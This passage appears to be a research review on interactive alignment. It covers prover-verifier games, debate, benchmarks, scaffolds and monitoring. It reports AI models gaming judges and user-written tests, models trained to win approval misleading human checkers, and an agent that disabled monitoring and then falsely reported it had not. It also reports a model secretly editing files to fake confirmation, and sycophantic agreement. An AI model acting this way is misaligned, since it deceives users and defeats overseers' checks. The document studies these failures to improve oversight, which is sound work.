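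Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed high for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. Its criticisms became much longer, and it won almost every debate. The final version limited criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. The study is good evidence that debate can protect a training objective, but no people took part, so it doesn't show that users would find the trained model's answers easier to check.

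### Can training make answers easier to check?

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this more directly. They first trained an OpenAI model on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

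The researchers then tried a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it tries to write convincing solutions that are wrong.
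3. The researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes these solutions, and repeat the game.

The prover's reward depends on its role, on whether the solution is correct and on how far the verifier's score is above the average for similar attempts:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.8 above average | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | 0.8 |
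| Correct or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

The sneaky role gives the verifier practice at catching errors, which makes it harder for the helpful prover to succeed with a solution that only looks right. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's and were correct far more often.

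This supports the expectation that training can help users check output, but mainly by preventing the damage that rewarding only correct answers would do. The training also made the model less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Training also became unstable when the verifier was too small relative to the prover, and when the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

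Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss by using one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. In their experiment with a small Llama model, the solver's solutions were correct for 57.0% of the problems and the translated solutions for 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both got 22.3% right. They didn't test the translations with people.

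Training requires the translator to keep the solver's answer but not the solver's method, so the translator has the same weakness as a surrogate process. Kirchner and colleagues had also suggested using a separate translator, partly because training a model on how its reasoning looks might encourage it to hide its intentions. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning makes that concern more credible.

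All these experiments used maths problems with known answers, but a request for a speech or a business plan has no known answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), prover-verifier games have mainly been used for training. One exception is Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed verifier questions the model about each answer during use. This method is much closer to evaluation alignment, but someone has to write the verifier by hand.

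### When training works against the checker

Training on human approval can have the opposite effect, because people may approve of an answer either because it is right or because its mistakes are hidden. Wen and colleagues tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

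| Wrong outputs that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with a reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, with a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The share of wrong programs that people accepted also rose 18.3 percentage points. Neither model became much more accurate. The question-answering model had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the errors people usually look for.

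The programming result is the most worrying for interactive alignment. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed the tests people wrote. Running a program is normally one of a user's best checks, but it reveals much less if training has already selected for programs that pass such checks.

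The models are now very old, and developers today can use many more tests. Still, the experiment is a good reason to be cautious about a claim by Vishwarupe and colleagues. They suggest that asking about the user's intent, showing uncertainty and taking responsibility for repairs together defend against reward hacking. This could work if the model reports its uncertainty honestly. But people in the experiment became confident that wrong answers were right, and a model trained to win approval might learn to sound certain.

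### How interfaces shape training

Interfaces influence training because developers use them to collect the judgements they turn into rewards. Shi argues that alignment researchers often treat these interfaces as a technical detail, even though the interfaces affect how good people's judgements are and how quickly people can make them.

For InstructGPT, the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI showed raters between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked them to rank the answers. Ranking K answers produces

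K × (K − 1) / 2

comparisons, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. But the comparisons from one ranking are closely related, and treating them as separate examples could make the reward model fit those few answers too closely. OpenAI therefore trained on all the comparisons from a prompt together. In this case, a choice about the raters' screen also changed the training method.

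Interactive Groupwise Comparison, a tool for training simulated agents, lets raters compare whole groups of movements at once. It groups similar movements on a circular chart and suggests which groups to compare. If a rater prefers one group of five movements to another group of five, that choice covers 25 possible pairs, and the tool samples from them to train the reward model. This saves work, but a rater who overlooks one bad movement in a good group could give the model several wrong examples.

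An interface for raters can affect many more people than an interface for users. If its layout makes long answers look more thorough, the reward model may learn to give long answers higher scores, and every user will then get longer answers. A better interface could benefit just as many people. Shi describes DxHF as a way to improve the quality of feedback, but gives no figures for how much it improves the feedback or the trained model.

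Ideas about interaction can also become training objectives, as with the models that developers have trained to ask clarifying questions.

### What benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks that developers use to compare models test little of what interactive alignment requires. Vishwarupe and colleagues extended their audit from 11 benchmarks to 16, including widely used ones like HELM and MMLU-Pro. Two coders used published papers and documentation to score each benchmark on eight dimensions. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores, for a kappa of 0.87.

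None of the 16 benchmarks, including the five added later, measures verification support. Only τ-bench gets partial credit for letting users steer the process. It tests agents that use tools and follow company policies while talking to a user, but the user's control is indirect and isn't part of the score.

Some of the benchmarks involve a lot of checking, but the checking helps the people running the test. MT-Bench, for example, uses another AI to judge a model's answers, but doesn't measure whether an answer helps its reader spot a mistake. The coders disagreed about HELM because it measures explanations. One gave it partial credit for verification support, while the other considered its explanation measures a diagnostic tool for researchers. They settled on a score of zero.

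Using real conversations doesn't solve the problem. Chatbot Arena received partial credit on four dimensions, but Arena-Hard, which takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, received it on only one.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give a medical example. One clinic passes a question about a drug interaction straight to a model. Another uses the same model but makes it ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before answering. The two systems will behave differently, but testing the model alone can't show which is safer.

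The audit may have found a gap because it used standards from human-computer interaction. A list of standards based on reward hacking or on understanding a model's internals would have produced different results. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that their list isn't neutral, but reply that another list would add to their findings without overturning them. They also cite the mapping as evidence that several of their dimensions matter to safety researchers.

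The reply is reasonable, but the mapping is too loose to settle the question. The audit also covers only benchmarks. Some safety researchers have tested in separate experiments whether people can judge an AI's output, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their 45-second checks, so the gap is in the routine tests developers use to compare models. A developer could narrow this gap by adding a similar exercise to an existing benchmark, giving people a mix of right and wrong answers from each model and counting how many of the wrong ones they catch.

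## Can a good interface make up for a misaligned or opaque model?

A good interface can make up for a model that misunderstands its user, and it can stop an agent from using some methods the user doesn't want. It helps much less against persuasive wrong answers or false reports, unless the user has evidence that the model didn't write and can't alter. With such evidence, users can often manage without understanding how the model works.

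### Two clinics, one model

The best argument for interfaces is that one model can behave very differently depending on what surrounds it. Vishwarupe and colleagues write this as

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the finished system. M is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. S is the scaffold, meaning everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, such as instructions, memory, tools and the interface. C is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision.

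Their two clinics have the same M, but only one makes the model ask about the patient before answering, so the difference in behaviour comes entirely from S. The system that asks is probably safer, and the clinic didn't have to retrain anything to get it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the effect with a user who takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. The drug makes the body hold on to potassium, and too much can be dangerous. With no special instructions, GPT-4o advises caution. When told to clarify first, it asks about the dose, kidney disease and recent blood tests. The user hasn't had any tests, so it advises against the supplement until they have. When told to help the user check its answer, it rates its confidence as moderate, lists its assumptions, names a blood test and the normal range for potassium, and describes when its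 advice would be wrong.

### One scaffold, three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this by giving 15 requests to three models under four sets of instructions. Twelve of the requests left out something important and three were complete. Blinded coders scored the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2, and when they disagreed, the lower score counted.

Claude mostly responded to each set of instructions as intended, but the other two models didn't. These are the average verification scores on the incomplete requests:

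| Instructions to the model | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

When the instructions asked for help with checking, Claude got full marks on all 12 transcripts, while GPT-4o's average didn't change. Llama gave the most help when the instructions didn't ask for it, although the differences between its rows weren't quite statistically significant.

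In the notation above, changing S changed B for one M but not for another, so the experiment is as much evidence that the model matters as that the interface does. A company that tested its scaffold on Claude and later switched to a cheaper model could lose all the help with checking, even if it kept the same instructions.

In the lisinopril conversation, which was an illustration and not part of the experiment, GPT-4o gave the kind of help that it mostly failed to give when tested. This suggests that it can help with checking at least sometimes, and that different wording might have worked better.

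No users took part, and the coders scored whether the model offered help, not whether the help was accurate. An answer that stated an invented normal range for potassium with "high confidence" could have scored 2.

The three complete requests served as a control. On these, Claude asked for less clarification, as it should, but gave about as much help with checking as before (0.75 on average, compared with 0.79). Vishwarupe and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned to support checking whether or not the user needs it. But the row in which the instructions required such help accounts for about 0.5 of the 0.79, so most of the help seems to come from following instructions. Help with checking can still be useful when a request is complete, since a model can give a wrong answer to a clear question.

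The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that an interface can compensate for a misaligned model. The scaffolds were instructions, and they worked because Claude followed them, which people can't rely on a misaligned model to do. The formula doesn't support the claim either, because it implies only that the scaffold matters, not that every bad model has a scaffold that would make it safe.

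### Which failures can an interface repair?

The answer depends on what has gone wrong:

| What goes wrong | Can an interface repair it? | What the repair depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads an incomplete request | Usually | The user answering a question or noticing the mistake |
| The agent uses means the user wouldn't accept | Often | Limits that the surrounding software enforces |
| The user lacks the expertise to see a mistake | Sometimes | A test or an expert separate from the model |
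| Training has made wrong answers persuasive | Seldom with ordinary checks | Checks the model hasn't learned to pass |
| The system reports its own actions falsely | Yes, if the actions leave a trace | A record the system can't edit |

Misreadings are the easiest to repair because the model can usually do the task once it has the missing information. For example, coding agents given vague descriptions recovered much of their lost success by questioning a simulated user. Developers can also learn from users' corrections. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' responses, because some failures appear only in real use. But this depends on users noticing that something is wrong, and a patient who gets bad advice about potassium may not notice and may thank the model.

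A limit in the surrounding software protects against unwanted means much better than an instruction does. An agent with no access to the traveller's personal card can't charge it, however it interprets the request. Knowing which limits to set is hard, and it gets harder as agents work for longer. If 1 action in 1,000 is unwanted, the chance that a task includes one rises from about 2% for 20 actions to about 63% for 1,000. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model that had failed in new ways, which tests before deployment had missed.

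Monitoring can stop such an agent, but sometimes too late. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. This is sensible, but testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that approval is a weaker safeguard than taking away the agent's access.

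A good interface can only partly make up for mistakes that the user lacks the expertise to spot. The lisinopril patient can't judge the pharmacology but can have a blood test, and the measured potassium level doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. The patient still relies on the model to name the right test, unless a doctor chooses it. Other answers, such as whether a new shop will make money, may be impossible to test until the shop has opened. The interface can then do little more than show that the answer is uncertain and suggest whom to ask.

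### Answers trained to persuade

In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers and programs from models after the models were trained with rewards for winning approval. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, trained them to use the interface, and paid them more for correct judgements.

| | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong judgements before training | Wrong judgements after training |
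|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, with a reward based on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Answers, with a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each question had two possible answers, so someone guessing would be wrong half the time. In the first row, people did worse than that.

People checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. One evaluator was certain that a program was correct because it passed all four tests they had written, but it passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests.

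Looking inside the model didn't help either. Wen and colleagues tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but no better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct rather than seeming correct, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less. On the reading questions, people were misled less partly because the explanations became unconvincing, so they marked themselves unsure more often.

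These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that much of the finding may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum post about the critique, says Wen maintains that the setup was realistic, but the commenter wasn't persuaded.

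Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and they write that this has happened in real products. But they question whether this experiment shows it happening under normal training. So the figures in the table shouldn't be read as the usual effect of training on human approval.

The critique does less to weaken the study's findings about people. Whatever produced the faulty programs, experienced programmers ran and tested them and still approved many. This is the more useful result for an interface designer.

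### Evidence the model doesn't control

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had removed the monitoring from a program it was migrating and then told the user that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

An interface that presented the agent's report more clearly would have made this worse, because the report was false. But comparing the code before and after would have shown that the monitoring was gone, whatever the agent wrote. More generally, evidence produced independently of the model remains useful even when the model's own account is unreliable.

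The evidence can even come from the same model, as long as it isn't the model's description of itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a test in which a user asks whether it is wrong not to tip when collecting food from a restaurant. When the user added that they thought it was wrong, the model agreed in 4 of 5 attempts. Without that opinion, the model answered in 14 of 15 attempts that not tipping wasn't wrong. A user could ask the model whether their opinion had influenced it, but would have to trust the reply. Asking the question again in a new conversation, without the opinion, is a better check. In this case, a single repeat would have revealed the change about 93% of the time.

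A little arithmetic shows why independence matters so much. Suppose 80 of every 100 programs are correct, and every correct program passes a certain check. If p is the share of faulty programs that also pass, then

chance that a program that passes is correct = 80 / (80 + 20 × p)

| The check | Faulty programs that pass | Chance that a program that passes is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports that the program works, as it always does | 100% | 80% |
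| Tests that the model has learned to pass | 90% | 82% |
| Tests that catch most faults | 30% | 93% |

The user learns nothing from the first check, because the model would give the same report either way. The second is nearly as useless, even if the user wrote the tests without the model's help. Evidence from outside the model can therefore still be unreliable if training has rewarded the model for passing that kind of check. A large set of varied or randomly generated tests should be harder to pass by accident of training than three or four obvious ones.

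Evidence can also mislead because the model has tampered with it. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about feedback from people who see only part of what happened, describes a model that gives a user a pleasing answer and secretly changes a file to make the answer appear true. A careful user who opens the file will find what looks like independent confirmation, even though the model wrote part of the file. This is a good reason to keep tests and logs where an agent can't edit them, even if the agent has never done anything suspicious.

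A complete record of 1,000 actions doesn't help a user who reads only the agent's summary, so the interface should probably compare the two and show any mismatch. In the migration example, it could list every safety feature the new program lacks that the old one had, next to the agent's claim that nothing had been removed.

### Does it matter that nobody can see inside?

AI models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The difficulty of monitoring may not matter much to a user who has a finished result to check. Somebody who asks a model for a sorting program can test the program on a range of lists, and wouldn't learn much more by studying the model.

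Opacity matters more when the user has to decide what an agent is allowed to do next, because there is no result to check yet. The user has to predict the agent's behaviour, and its past behaviour is a reliable guide only if future tasks are similar. OpenAI tested its long-running model before using it but still met failures it hadn't anticipated. Better understanding of the model's internals might have given a warning, although a method that works on one kind of misbehaviour can miss another, as the detector did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

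OpenAI considers safeguards around a model secondary to the model's own alignment. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company describes the model's underlying alignment as the main way to avoid harm from misalignment in large public releases, and adds, "There is no substitute for this." OpenAI values monitoring mainly because it makes misbehaviour visible.

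In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi argues that looking at individual failures to find the underlying problem can work, but that a developer who only patches one failure after another is "sitting on a time bomb". Most interface fixes are such patches. A permission prompt for uploads stops bad uploads but leaves the model just as likely to do something else that nobody thought of.

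That seems right as a warning to developers, who can change the model. It is less useful to a user or a company that has bought access to someone else's model, because they can change only what surrounds it. Patches can also lead to better models if developers study the failures they reveal. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI used the failures to build new tests and to work on the model's alignment over long tasks.

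### What the proposal's authors concede

Terry and colleagues accept that each of their three gulfs may be theoretically impossible to bridge fully once AI is advanced enough. Their reasons don't involve deception, which they mostly leave aside, so the problem would remain even if the AI were perfectly honest.

Such an impossibility doesn't settle what happens in a particular case. Terry and colleagues also mention that checking the correctness of arbitrary code is undecidable, which means no single method can give the right verdict on every program. People still check particular programs every day, and a TODO app isn't hard to check. The Validation Gulf could likewise be unbridgeable in general but narrow enough to bridge in many ordinary tasks. Terry and colleagues expect full bridging to become impossible for "many user-task combinations", not for all.

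This is only moderately reassuring, because people will presumably give the most advanced systems tasks that they can't do themselves and often can't check either.

### Would a better model make the interface unnecessary?

A better model makes some interface features unnecessary. People need less advice on wording prompts when the model understands ordinary requests, and less help repairing a spreadsheet formula when the first one is right. This does not mean that a good enough model would need only a text box.

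Some of what users want isn't in their requests. Suppose 100 people each ask an AI to plan a weekend in Lisbon for their parents. Ten of them have a parent who can't manage stairs, but none of them mention it. If the AI has no other information and gives everyone the same plan, it can include the steep old streets and fail ten families, or avoid them and give the other ninety a duller weekend. More intelligence doesn't solve this, because the 100 requests are identical.

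The AI could get the missing information from earlier conversations, but it would need a memory, which is part of the scaffold. It could ask the user about stairs, and a better model may well be more likely to think of doing so. But asking is part of specification alignment, so the better model would be doing interactive alignment well, not removing the need for it. The AI could also offer two plans and let the user choose, which again requires the user to take part.

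Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a study with real users that would test this more directly. The tasks would include trips with unstated dietary or accessibility needs, and each participant would use the same model with all four scaffolds. The researchers would measure:

- whether the result met needs the user hadn't mentioned
- how often the user, and how often the system, noticed and corrected a misunderstanding
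- whether the user's confidence matched the system's actual accuracy
- whether the user could explain afterwards what the system had done and why.

The case for interfaces would be much weaker if a stronger model with a plain text box did as well on these measures as a weaker model with a good scaffold. The first measure would be the hardest to match with a text box, for the same reason as in the Lisbon example.

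A better model also wouldn't remove the need for permission, because correctly guessing what a traveller wants isn't the same as having their consent. A more capable agent would be better at finding other ways to pay for a flight, so the traveller would have more reason to say in advance which ones it may use.
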